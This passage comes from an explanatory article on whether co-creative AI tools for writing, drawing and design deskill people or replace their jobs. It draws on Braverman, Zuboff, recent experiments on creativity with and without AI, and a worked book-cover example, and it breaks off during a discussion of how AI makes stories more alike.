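# Deskilling and Job Replacement as Ethical Concerns about Co-Creative AI

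## What co-creative AI tools do and why they are disputed

Co-creative AI tools are computer systems that contribute ideas or material to a creative work alongside a person. A novelist might ask one for another way to end a chapter, or a designer might ask for twenty versions of a logo and redraw the best. The tools' makers promote them as augmenting human creativity, meaning that they help people make better work or more of it. Critics object that the tools cause deskilling, in which people who rely on them lose abilities or never gain them, and job replacement, in which people lose paid work to the tools.

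Most of these tools run on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code from instructions. Developers train such a system on a very large collection of existing works, which adjusts it to patterns in them, such as which words tend to follow which, or what shapes and colours go with the word "harbour". A user then types an instruction, called a prompt, and the system produces something that fits both the prompt and those patterns. Many image generators do this by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt remains. The noise usually differs between runs, so the picture does too. A person can therefore get a picture by describing it, without being able to draw it, which was not possible with a brush or an ordinary drawing program. Most of the dispute stems from this difference.

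According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make about 4 billion images a week with the company's models, and an image can take as little as six seconds on a low quality setting. AI tools now also produce video and design work. Adobe (2026), whose programs many professional designers use, announced in November that its Firefly service can turn a storyboard into a finished video cut and change one object in an image without altering the rest.

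### Three kinds of creative system

*Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI* (Rezwana and Maher, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of creative system, a division common in research on the subject. A standalone generator produces work with no person involved in the creative process. A creativity support tool helps a person create but contributes no creative content. In a co-creative system, the person and the machine both contribute.

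OpenAI's image generator comes close to a standalone generator when a user types one prompt and takes the first result, although the user still has to think of the prompt. Photoshop's Quick Compare, which Adobe (2026) added in November along with other functions for its professional programs, is an example of a support tool. It shows an image before and after an edit but adds nothing to the image.

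Froggi-Draw, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, is co-creative. The user doodles on a canvas and types a word or two, and an image model adds strokes to the same drawing. The user decides when the model draws and how much it adds. In *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (Menon, Jayaram and colleagues, 2026), eight people, some experienced artists and some novices, drew with it every day for a week. One participant used it to get around a difficulty, giving it the part of a doodle they expected to struggle with. Another used it as something to learn from, having it draw a bird and then imitating the bird's style in the rest of the picture. One said that a drawing to which the system had contributed a lot "doesn't really feel like mine". The study was a pilot, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone drew better or worse at the end.

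Co-creative systems differ in who takes the initiative. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 62 papers on such systems. At one end is Cobbie, a sketching robot that draws only when the user hands it the pen, and only in the area the user picks. At the other is NOISA, a musical system that monitors how engaged a performer is and plays its own melody when engagement drops. Drawing systems have mostly stayed near Cobbie's end. *CoBrush* (2026), a paper on painting robots, describes them as largely reactive: they complete, refine or embellish what the user has drawn and contribute little to the overall composition. The paper offers a planning system as a remedy.

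Researchers disagree about how to classify these tools. Singh and colleagues class DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI image generator, as a support tool, like the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly, because, they argue, the user alone supplies the new idea and judges its value. In *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, Haase and Pokutta (2024) use four levels instead of three kinds. From lowest to highest, these are: the "digital pen", which adds nothing creative; the specialist, which carries out one bounded task; the general assistant; and the full co-creator, which contributes as an equal. They class the image generator Midjourney as an assistant, and found co-creators only in particular domains.

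The argument for classifying DALL-E as support works when the user writes a page of exact description, but works badly when the user types "lighthouse, dusk" and leaves the composition, the light and every line to the model. The labels therefore describe a particular use of a program better than the program itself, and the same is true of the two terms central to the rest of the dispute.

### Automation and augmentation

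Automation means using a machine to do a task in a person's place. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a task better or do more of it.

Adobe's Creative Agent, an assistant that operates the company's editing programs on the user's behalf, can be used both to augment work and to automate it. A video editor can guide it step by step, have it draw up a plan that she revises and approves, or let it run on its own. Adobe is also previewing a version that continues recurring work while the user is away. In Premiere, Adobe's video program, the agent can adjust colour and exposure across a whole sequence. An editor who tries three looks this way and picks one has augmented her work, while one who accepts whatever the agent produces has automated that part of it. Adobe says professionals stay in control because they choose when to delegate. The software does let them choose, but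 with a tight deadline or a limited client budget they may not have that choice in practice.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes figures on how often they are used for augmentation and for automation. It classes a conversation as augmentation when the user learns something, works through successive versions of a task or gets feedback. PPC Land reported that such conversations made up 53% of those on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in February 2026, compared with 52% the previous November. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that automation was dominant where other companies' software calls the models directly. These figures cover every kind of work, and programming accounts for a large share. They also describe how a conversation went and do not measure its effect on the user. An author who sends a paragraph back five times until it reads well counts under augmentation,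 even if she wrote none of it.

### Where the ideal of augmentation comes from

People hoped that computers would strengthen their thinking long before generative AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He had logged his own working time and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He contrasted his partnership with automation, in which the people who remain mostly do whatever engineers have failed to automate. He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions. He guessed that it would be useful for about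 15 years, but added that the figure might be 10 or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, turned the hope into a research programme. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Its example is an architect at a screen who decides on the excavation, the walls and the fittings, while the computer, his "clerk", draws the building from any side and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation, which were physical tools, language, methods and training, so the user's own skill was part of the design. But he wanted to improve the whole system of trained person plus equipment, and said he was not trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. A person can therefore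 be augmented in Engelbart's sense and still perform no better without the equipment than before, or even worse.

Stockman (2024), in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, argues that products such as Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, carry on this tradition. Copilot saves time on searching and summarising, and users address it in everyday language, as both men had hoped. Stockman's evidence is largely Microsoft's marketing, which shows that the aims are similar but not how the products affect users. She also warns about responsibility, the reliability of knowledge and the value placed on the human side. Licklider, however, left the forming of hypotheses to people and gave machines the clerical work, and Engelbart's clerk never proposed a building, which an image generator can now do in seconds.

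### One book cover, made three ways

A small publisher with a novel about a lighthouse keeper would ordinarily hire a freelance illustrator for the cover, and the job would go through five stages. In the brief, the publisher describes the book and its likely buyers. The illustrator then makes rough sketches to find a composition, and develops the chosen sketch into a final drawing. Colouring sets the mood and determines what the viewer notices first. Finally, the publisher asks for revisions, such as more room for the title or an older-looking keeper.

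AI can be used in this job in very different ways. The publisher can generate the cover without an illustrator. Someone in the office types the brief as a prompt, picks one of the results and asks for changes. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes comments that users can pin to a spot on the image, so that "make him older" changes only the face.

Or the publisher hires the illustrator as usual, and she draws sketches that a tool finishes. The same OpenAI release introduced Sketch, a feature that turns a user's rough outline and description of a style into a complete image. The illustrator chooses the composition and corrects the result, but the model does the final drawing and colouring.

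In the remaining arrangement, the illustrator does all the drawing herself and uses the tool only for criticism. She uploads her nearly finished cover to a chat model and asks what a customer would notice at the size of a postage stamp. The model's reply is that the lamp and the title compete for attention. She thinks about it, agrees, and dims the lamp by hand. Rezwana and Maher found a group of research systems of this general type, which they call advisory because the systems evaluate the work as well as add to it. Singh and colleagues count a critique as a creative contribution, so this arrangement can also be co-creation by their definition.

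| Stage | Publisher generates the cover | Illustrator sketches, tool finishes | Illustrator draws, tool criticises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | Publisher | Publisher and illustrator | Publisher and illustrator |
| Rough sketches | Tool | Illustrator | Illustrator |
| Final drawing | Tool | Tool | Illustrator |
| Colouring | Tool | Tool | Illustrator |
| Revisions | Tool, at the publisher's request | Tool and illustrator | Illustrator, with the tool's comments |

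Whether a use counts as automation or augmentation can depend on whose work one considers. The publisher's employee who goes through a dozen rounds of changes with the generator is doing something she could not do before, so to her it looks like augmentation. The illustrator the publisher didn't hire would call it automation. OpenAI remarks that nobody needs to be a professional artist to use Sketch, which benefits the employee but not the illustrator.

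### The two concerns and the reply

Concern about deskilling covers abilities that fade from lack of use, abilities that learners never acquire, and jobs that lose their skilled tasks. If the illustrator let the tool finish every cover for three years, critics would expect her drawing and colouring to weaken. They would worry more about her assistant, who would never have learned either skill.

Job replacement happens when people lose paid work because AI, or fewer people using AI, now does it. The generated cover is a direct example, because the publisher pays no illustrator. Job replacement can also be less direct. If illustrators who leave the finishing to a tool can each deliver three covers in the time one used to take, and publishers want no more covers than before, fewer illustrators are needed.

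Artists can lose skill and work independently. An illustrator who loses commissions to a generator may draw as well as ever, while one who lets a tool finish her sketches may have plenty of work but draw less well. Neither loss is enough to show that someone has wronged her. She would also have lost the job if the publisher had used a photograph, and few people would call that an injustice. There are therefore three separate questions: whether people lose skill, whether they lose work, and whether either loss wrongs somebody.

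Defenders of the tools answer both concerns by arguing that AI augments people's work. People keep the decisions that matter and spend less time on drudgery, so they can take on projects that were out of reach. Some researchers in human-centred AI and hybrid intelligence add that design can protect skills or even build them. Haase and Pokutta grant that digital tools bring a risk of losing skills, but argue that AI will benefit creative work most where its designers aim to enhance human creativity rather than replace it. Their strongest example comes from the board game Go. Players who helped to train AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, became markedly better at the game, and Haase and Pokutta believe the improvement lasted after the training sessions ended. The players still chose all their own moves, much as the illustrator who asks only for criticism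 still draws every line.

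## What deskilling means

"Deskilling" can mean either that a person loses skills or that a job comes to require less skill. The debate about deskilled jobs goes back to the American Marxist Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers break up skilled work to control it and pay less for it.

### Braverman's thesis

Braverman gives the example of a tinsmith making funnels. If he needs one, he makes it from start to finish. If he needs a hundred, he marks them all out, then cuts them all, then rolls them all, because that is quicker. He has divided the work into steps, but he still does every step and needs as much skill as before. For Braverman, the harm comes when an employer gives each step to a different worker, who then does nothing else.

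The English mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832 why dividing a job by skill saves money. A worker who does the whole job must have enough skill for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy parts. Suppose a book cover takes five hours of composition at £50 an hour, and fifteen hours of colouring that someone with less training would do for £20 an hour. An illustrator who does both at £50 an hour costs £1,000. Splitting the work between two people costs £550, although nobody works any faster. Braverman found the same logic in American meatpacking, which had more than thirty specialties and twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The men paid 50 cents made only the most delicate cuts.

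Employers also gain control. Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", studied how machinists cut metal. A machinist at a lathe chose the speed, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and other variables. Taylor counted twelve, spent 26 years testing them and put the results on a kind of slide rule. Machinists then had to follow instructions instead of their own experience. Braverman saw three principles in this: managers collect the workers' knowledge, keep the planning for themselves, and use what they know to dictate each step. His term for dividing planning from doing was the separation of conception from execution. Taylor openly aimed to have men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, run almost all the machines.

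Braverman believed that employers would divide mental work in the same way, so his thesis could extend to illustration. It fits a publisher whose art director plans every cover and pays someone junior to finish it. It fits less well when an illustrator sketches and a tool does the final drawing, because she keeps the conception and gives up the execution, the reverse of what happened to Taylor's machinists. An image generator that chooses the composition also takes over some of the conception, which Taylor had reserved for managers.

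### The dispute that followed

Some critics accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he had answered that objection in his introduction. The problem of measurement was harder to answer. Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) criticised the thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, using the computerisation of clerical work to show weaknesses in its method. A case study can document the decline of one craft without showing that skill fell across the economy, since new occupations may need new skills. Attewell and Rule had already reported both deskilling and upgrading in 1984, but found it difficult to tell which predominated, according to Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*.

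A well-known case of upskilling comes from paper mills, which Shoshana Zuboff studied for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators there had judged pulp by feeling and smelling it. After computers took over the process, they had to work out the pulp's condition from patterns in data, an ability Zuboff called intellective skill. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, explains why Zuboff thought workers could gain from this. A computer automates a process but also records it, which Zuboff called "informating", and a worker who studies the records may come to understand the process better than the manager does. At one mill, operators began to do part of their managers' work.

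Managers could also feel threatened and use the records to watch workers instead of letting them learn. A Los Angeles Times review (1988) reported that Zuboff expected closer scrutiny of workers in the short term. A more hostile review, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, objected that her evidence was highly contradictory. It also quoted an engineer who said the new work required an operator to see a dash on the screen and picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

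An operator who can no longer judge pulp by hand but can read a control system has lost one skill and gained another. Researchers had no agreed scale for comparing the two, so it remained unclear whether skill was rising or falling overall. The answer also depended on whether they measured jobs or people. Braverman wrote mainly about what jobs demand, whereas many recent writers on AI are more concerned with what people can still do.

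### Three processes under one name

Skill atrophy is the decline of an existing ability through lack of use. Failure to acquire skill means that a learner does not develop an ability because the machine does the work that would have taught it. Removal of skilled tasks changes a job so that the work left for people takes less skill than before.

Researchers use other names for these. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reserves "deskilling" for the loss of acquired abilities and calls failure to acquire skill "upskilling inhibition". It links its use of "deskilling" to Braverman's, but he was describing how employers reorganise jobs, which can happen without anyone's ability declining. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses "never-skilling" when an ability never forms, and "mis-skilling" when a learner picks up a flawed ability that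 looks like the real thing. A student who learned from generated pictures to paint shadows falling towards the sun would be mis-skilled, which is a kind of failure to acquire skill because he still can't paint shadows. Philosophers have extended the vocabulary further. Shannon Vallor writes about moral skills, and Avigail Ferdman distinguishes skills from capacities.

Each of the three processes can occur without the others. Suppose the illustrator of the lighthouse cover has always left the colouring of her covers to a colleague, and has kept up her own colouring by making a comic at weekends. If she now lets a tool colour the comic, her colouring skill may fade although her job has not changed. An art student who has a tool colour all his exercises may never learn to colour, though he has no job to lose tasks from and no colouring skill to forget. If a publisher starts accepting only sketches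 and has a tool finish them, the illustrator's job immediately loses the final drawing, but she may keep her skill by drawing every evening.

In practice one process can lead to another. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (2025), a later version of their paper, describes a company that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied. Its accountants relied so heavily on a software package that they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it, and this disrupted the company when it switched to a less automated program.

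In January 2026, Anthropic calculated what would be left of various jobs without the tasks that people were already giving to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning but keep selling tickets and collecting payments, so their work would need less skill. Property managers' work would need more skill, because they would lose bookkeeping but keep negotiating contracts. The calculation was hypothetical, and Anthropic did not observe either job changing. It also cannot show whether any travel agent has become worse at planning trips.

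### Skill, pay and similarity

An illustrator's fee can halve while her drawing stays the same. If publishers can get an acceptable cover from a generator, they have less reason to pay for hers, however good it is. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, treats this fall in the market price of a skill as part of deskilling, because people with little training can do the work with AI and so push wages down, although the illustrator herself has not lost any skill.

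Removing tasks from a job can also raise or lower its pay, depending on which tasks go. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) found that wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had eliminated the inexpert tasks. Fewer people can do the work that remains, which pushes up its pay. Where automation had eliminated expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose pay and employment changed in different ways after the same computerisation of routine work.

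Homogenisation, the growing similarity of different people's work, is separate from all of these. Ten accomplished illustrators who each start from a generator's first suggestion may all put the lighthouse on the left, even though any of them could have drawn something else.

### When a tool leaves room for skill

Crowston and Bolici propose a model to predict when an AI system will reduce the need for skill. Someone using the system goes through five steps:

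1. Assess the task.
2. Give the system an input, if it needs one.
3. Assess the result.
4. Accept it, edit it or ask for another.
5. Complete the task.

A worker may be able to use skill in writing the prompt, evaluating the output and editing it. Some systems leave room for all three, and some for hardly any.

The model compares experts with novices. Suppose that without a tool, experts' covers score 80 out of 100 and novices' score 50, a gap of 30 points. If the tool raises the scores to 85 and 80, the gap shrinks to 5, which Crowston and Bolici call levelling. If it raises them to 95 and 55, the gap grows to 40, and the tool has a multiplier effect. The tool can also leave the gap unchanged, even if everybody works faster.

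AI is likely to level the performance of experts and novices when the input comes ready-made and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, because the expert then has no step at which to outperform the novice. Crowston and Bolici equate this levelling with deskilling. They expect experts to benefit more when the user has to write the prompt or when the output needs knowledgeable checking and repair. Existing skills then keep their value, and workers may also need to develop new ones in prompting and evaluation, which would be upskilling.

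Two of the studies they review are useful to compare because both systems took their input automatically. In a study of 5,179 customer service agents, the system read the chat with the customer and suggested documents that might help. Novice and low-skilled agents became 34% more productive, while the most skilled gained very little. The other study gave 80 medical record coders a system that suggested codes. Those with more experience of the task gained most, since they could spot wrong suggestions faster. These results fit the model, because evaluating the suggestions was easy in customer service but took expertise in medical coding.

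The evidence on prompting fits less well. Crowston and Bolici found no study in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage. In two studies where people could prompt fairly freely, the less skilled still gained more. Crowston and Bolici suggest that exact wording may matter little because language models are good at interpreting loose requests. But business consultants who had a short introduction to prompting did somewhat better than those who had none, so prompting may be a skill that people can learn quickly.

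People don't always use their skills, even when their work leaves room for them. In one experiment, recruiters with a less accurate AI system read job applications more carefully and judged them better than recruiters with a more accurate one. Among those with the more accurate system, the more experienced recruiters did worse than the less experienced ones.

Upskilling can also happen when a system completely takes over a routine part of the work. In a study of 40 agents selling credit cards, an AI system made the first call for half of them and screened out people who weren't interested. Those agents then had the harder job of persuading the rest, and the best of them were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the worst. The model's three skills don't explain this result, because the agents did the selling without AI. The result is closer to the automation of inexpert tasks that Autor and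 Thompson describe.

For the book cover, a lot depends on how much skill it takes to judge the results. If the publisher's employee can tell as well as an illustrator which of twenty generated covers is best, the tool will remove the illustrator's advantage. The illustrator keeps an advantage if it takes a trained eye to notice, for example, that the dark blues will print as black. Post-editing, the paid work of checking and repairing a machine's draft, can likewise take a lot of skill or very little.

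Levelling is evidence about how much skill a task requires, so it is closest to the removal of skilled tasks. In an experiment by Campero and colleagues, 50 people who were not programmers built a web page with a language model's help, and nearly all finished in about the same time as professionals. The researchers concluded, much as Babbage had, that the professionals' work could now go to less skilled people for lower pay. But the professionals had not become worse programmers, and Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices who use such systems learn to do the task on their own.

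### Lost, moved or exchanged

When someone stops using a skill, it may be lost, with nothing comparable gained. It may move to other people, as the machinists' knowledge moved to Taylor's planners. Or the person may replace it with another skill, as the operators in Zuboff's paper mill did.

A shopkeeper who has used a calculator for years may have become slow at long multiplication, which is skill atrophy. If her son never learned it because he always had a calculator, he has failed to acquire the skill. Either of them may have traded the skill for a more useful one, but only if they used the time they saved to learn it. Both still need part of the old skill. If the shopkeeper types 48 × 210 instead of 48 × 21, she gets 10,080, and she will catch the error only if she can estimate that the answer should be about 1,000. Crowston told Communications of the ACM that checking a calculation is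 one of the skills society should treat as non-negotiable.

A photographer who never learned to paint has not lost a skill, and he has failed to acquire one only if he would otherwise have learned to paint. An apprentice in a portrait studio who was given a camera instead of being taught to mix colours did miss that training, though he may have gained skill with light, timing and exposure in exchange. Defenders of image generators sometimes compare the people who use them to photographers. How well the comparison holds depends on how much skill those people develop. One way to test this is to see whether people with long practice at directing a generator get better pictures than beginners.

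An art director who no longer draws but judges other people's drawings well has probably exchanged one skill for another. Her drawing has weakened, but years of choosing covers have improved her judgment. This can happen without a machine, as she could have stopped drawing when she started to manage illustrators. But she may have needed to draw to learn to judge so well. If so, a successor who has only ever chosen between generated images may lack both skills. Crowston and Bolici raise the same problem about companies that automate entry-level work, where new employees still have to learn enough to oversee the system.

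### What a study has to measure

A study that scores people's work while they are using AI can't tell us what they could do without it. To detect skill atrophy, researchers need a baseline, meaning a measurement of people's unaided ability before they start using AI, and then an unassisted test after a period of use. They also need a comparison group that did not use AI, because scores can change for other reasons, such as a harder second test. The estimated effect of AI is

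(users' later score − users' baseline) − (non-users' later score − non-users' baseline).

If scores on a drawing test fell from 70 to 64 among illustrators who used a tool, and from 70 to 69 among those who did not, the estimated effect of the tool is a loss of 5 points. The estimate is more reliable if illustrators are assigned to the groups at random, since those who choose to use a tool may have been drawing less anyway.

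The comparison group matters even more when measuring failure to acquire skill, because learners who use AI may improve and still learn less than they would have without it. Suppose art students who use an AI tool go from 20 to 35 on an unassisted test, while those who don't use it go from 20 to 50. Without the second group, the tool would look like a success, although its users gained 15 points less than they would have otherwise.

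To tell whether a job has lost skilled tasks, researchers need a record of what workers did before and after the tool arrived, and a judgement of how much skill each task takes. Testing people can't provide this information. Similar workplaces that did not adopt the tool can serve as the comparison.

All three kinds of study take time. An afternoon's experiment may show that people put less thought into a task when they have help, but an experienced illustrator's drawing skills could take years to decline, and an employer may not redesign a job until long after buying the software. A systematic review by Natali and colleagues found little such evidence even in medicine, where the worry about deskilling is well established. Of its 22 papers, six were interview studies and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Natali and colleagues called for longitudinal studies, which follow the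 same people over time.

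## Does AI help weaken people's own creativity?

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) report two creativity experiments with 1,100 participants in total. Both ended with a test that participants took unassisted. One experiment was on divergent thinking, or coming up with many different ideas, and the other was on convergent thinking, or finding the single answer that fits.

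### Ideas, hints and answers

In the first experiment, 460 people took the Alternate Uses Test, in which participants see the name of an everyday object and have two minutes to list creative uses for it, however silly. Trousers, for instance, could serve as a flag. Everyone did this for three objects, played the video game Snake for a minute as a distraction, and then did it for one more object without help.

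The researchers randomly varied the help people got in the first three rounds. One group had none. The ideas group saw seven uses for each object from OpenAI's GPT-4o and was free to copy them. The strategies group saw seven tips from GPT-4o on how to think of uses, drawn from the brainstorming technique SCAMPER, but no actual uses. Kumar and colleagues wanted these tips to resemble coaching and hoped people would keep benefiting from them afterwards.

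A program trained on human ratings scored the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. In the rounds with help, the three groups were about equally original. The ideas group did not make full use of GPT-4o's suggestions, which scored 3.25 on average, nearly half a point more than the ideas the group submitted. In the final round, the strategies group was less original than the no-AI group (p = 0.009; a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the strategies made no difference). The ideas group did not differ from the no-AI group. All three groups listed similar numbers of ideas.

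The second experiment used word puzzles from the Remote Associates Test. A player sees three words and has a minute to find a fourth that goes with each. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book", as in bookshelf, logbook and bookworm. The 640 participants solved three puzzles with or without help, played Snake, and then tried two more without help. GPT-4o gave the answer group its solution to each puzzle. It gave the guidance group lists of words associated with each puzzle word and encouraged them to find the connection themselves, for example by jotting words down.

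The answer group did best while it had help. On the unaided puzzles, the guidance group's accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower than the no-AI group's (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). Each person had two puzzles, so this is about one fewer solved puzzle for every five people. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat each person's two puzzles as if they came from different people.

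| Help in the practice rounds | Unassisted result, compared with the no-AI group |
| --- | --- |
| Ready-made ideas | No difference in originality |
| Strategies for finding ideas | Less original (p = 0.009) |
| Answers to the puzzles | No significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.682) |
| Guidance towards the answers | 10.6 points less accurate (p = 0.005) |

### Why the coaching did worst

The groups given coach-like help did worst in both experiments, so the results don't support the assumption that hints are better for people than answers. They don't establish that hints are worse either, because the strategies group was not significantly less original than the ideas group (p = 0.126), and the guidance group was not significantly less accurate than the answer group (p = 0.064). Kumar and colleagues write in their discussion that guidance led to worse results than answers did, which is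 a stronger claim than their test supports.

They offer several explanations. The hints were longer than the answers, so people in the coached groups had more to read and may have been more tired by the end. Long lists of related words may also have hindered the sudden insight that these puzzles need, or people may have come to depend on the hints. The coaching was also poor by human standards. It was a fixed block of text that didn't take into account what the person had already tried, as a teacher would, and participants couldn't ask GPT-4o anything.

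People's impressions of the help did not reliably reflect its effects. The ideas group found the last round easier than the others did, but its ideas were no more original. In the puzzle experiment, all three groups rated their own creativity lower at the end than at the start, and the guidance group's rating fell more than twice as much as the no-AI group's.

Each session lasted only ten to twelve minutes, with a one-minute break before the test, and the participants were crowd workers paid about $1.50. Skills don't atrophy that quickly, so the results can't show deskilling of that kind. They are closer to a failure to acquire skill, because the no-AI group had just had three rounds of real practice and the coached groups had perhaps had less. Even this is uncertain, since fatigue can lower scores in the same way as learning less. Neither task involves a professional craft. An illustrator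 planning the lighthouse cover uses knowledge of composition, printing and what readers expect from a novel that took her years to build, and listing uses for a shoe doesn't test that knowledge.

### A month after ChatGPT

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 university students over 30 days. Everyone worked alone on the first day, and half of them used GPT-4 for the next five. Everyone worked alone again on day 7 and did one more task alone on day 30. Each day of the experiment had two tasks: three minutes of listing uses for an object, and an untimed product problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual reality glasses. The raters did not know who had used ChatGPT.

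ChatGPT helped the students a great deal while they had it. On the last day of use, its users scored 39.8 for the novelty of the uses they suggested for objects, while the students without it scored 14.8. A day later, ChatGPT's former users scored 17.6 without it, and the other students scored 13.0. The former users had lost most of their advantage, but they had not fallen behind the students who never used it.

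The students' first-day scores make it possible to estimate the effect as the difference between the two groups' changes. For novelty this gives

(17.60 − 8.78) − (13.02 − 7.50) = 3.30,

a small gain for the ChatGPT users. For usefulness it gives

(26.73 − 34.35) − (27.27 − 29.92) = −4.97,

a small loss. Liu and colleagues compared the groups on each day and did not test these changes, so both could easily be noise. Their text reports no significant difference in creativity after ChatGPT was gone. Their table of results does mark two of the eleven comparisons from days 7 and 30 as significant, and both favour the former ChatGPT users.

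Liu and colleagues nevertheless warn of "skill degradation", but the creativity scores in their study don't support that. The students who had used ChatGPT returned to the level of the control group, which would also have happened if ChatGPT had neither improved nor harmed their creativity. With about thirty students in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline. Five days is also a short time for creative ability to decline.

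### A week at work, three months in law, five years of painting

Experiments in real workplaces have mostly measured what people do with AI. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2023 experiment in which a randomly chosen half of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consulting firm were given ChatGPT. After about a week, supervisors who didn't know about the experiment rated the ChatGPT users' creativity at 4.14 out of 5, against 3.05 for the rest. Outside raters also judged the users' proposals for protecting employees' privacy more novel, by a smaller margin (3.11 against 2.78).

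Sun and colleagues trace the improvement to better access to information and more freedom to switch tasks or take a break. Employees gained these mainly if they habitually planned their work and checked whether their approach was succeeding. Those who did little of this got no clear benefit. These habits can be taught, so a company might raise its employees' creativity by training them as well as buying software. But the researchers did not retest the employees without ChatGPT. Pett reports in an article for Rice University's business school that the researchers consider the long-term effects unclear and see a risk that heavy reliance could weaken autonomy and learning.

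A longer experiment, in legal drafting, did include an unassisted task. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca et al., 2026), a review of research up to October 2026, describes a three-month study of 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. An AI drafting assistant improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors'. But when the lawyers later had to mark up a document without AI, the advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers who had used the assistant, and the juniors showed no average gain. Experienced people may therefore learn something from such a tool, perhaps because they can tell which of its suggestions are good. The result may not apply to creative work, since a patent has much stricter requirements than a novel or a book cover.

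Riva and colleagues found that most of the evidence on individuals covers minutes to weeks. The longest studies of artists run for years but don't measure ability. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. The study began with 17 painters, 11 of them professionals, and 13 remained at the end. The painters tended to resist AI at first, then adopted it for practical reasons, often under pressure from their peers, and later reconsidered what they wanted from it. Five years is long enough for someone's drawing to get worse, but the study examined attitudes and practices and did not test the painters' drawing.

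*Where Does the Human End?* (2026), which also covers five years of Chinese digital painting, uses interviews to examine which parts of their work painters gave to AI and which they kept. The painters repeatedly revised that division, and worries about copyright, authorship and creative labour limited what they would hand over. Such interviews can at least identify the skills that painters have stopped practising, which a later test should measure.

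The experiments also used models that are now old. The students and the consultants used ChatGPT in 2023, and Kumar's participants used GPT-4o. Many of the people who saw GPT-4o's ideas preferred their own. If a model's suggestions were clearly better, people might copy more and practise less, or they might learn more from what they see.

### Writers who see AI as a rival

In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 people in the United States who write for a living, in fields such as marketing, publishing and education. They measured how much each writer saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator on separate scales, so a writer could score high on both.

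Writers who saw AI as a rival tended to report more skill maintenance, which means continuing to practise a skill after mastering it. Those who saw it as a collaborator tended to report higher productivity and job satisfaction. Writers who saw it strongly as both reported high skill maintenance and productivity, but were less satisfied than those who saw it only as a collaborator.

Survey respondents reported whether they put more or less effort into developing 21 skills, including finding a character's voice and persuading clients, than they had before using generative AI. The survey did not test their writing. Varanasi and colleagues give three reasons for asking about effort. People may not notice that a skill is fading. People who produce as many articles as ever with AI may believe they are still practising when they could no longer write one alone. And people often play down a decline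 because admitting it is embarrassing.

These are good reasons not to ask writers whether they have got worse, but effort is only a rough measure of skill. A columnist who writes every day may stay equally good without special effort, and a frightened copywriter may take three courses and improve very little. The same embarrassment can also distort answers about effort, since few professionals like to say they have stopped trying.

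Varanasi and colleagues describe collaboration with AI as coming "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but their survey questioned people only once, so it can't establish that skills deteriorated over time. Writers who already worked hard at their craft may also have been the most inclined to see AI as a rival. The average answer on effort was 4.59 on a seven-point scale. If the midpoint meant no change, the typical writer was putting in slightly more effort than before.

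### Better stories that are more alike

Some of the best-known research on AI and creativity is about homogenisation. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories, which 600 others then judged. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), which Doshi and Hauser co-wrote, explains that each story was eight sentences long, and that some participants wrote alone while others could get up to five three-sentence story ideas from an AI model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more.

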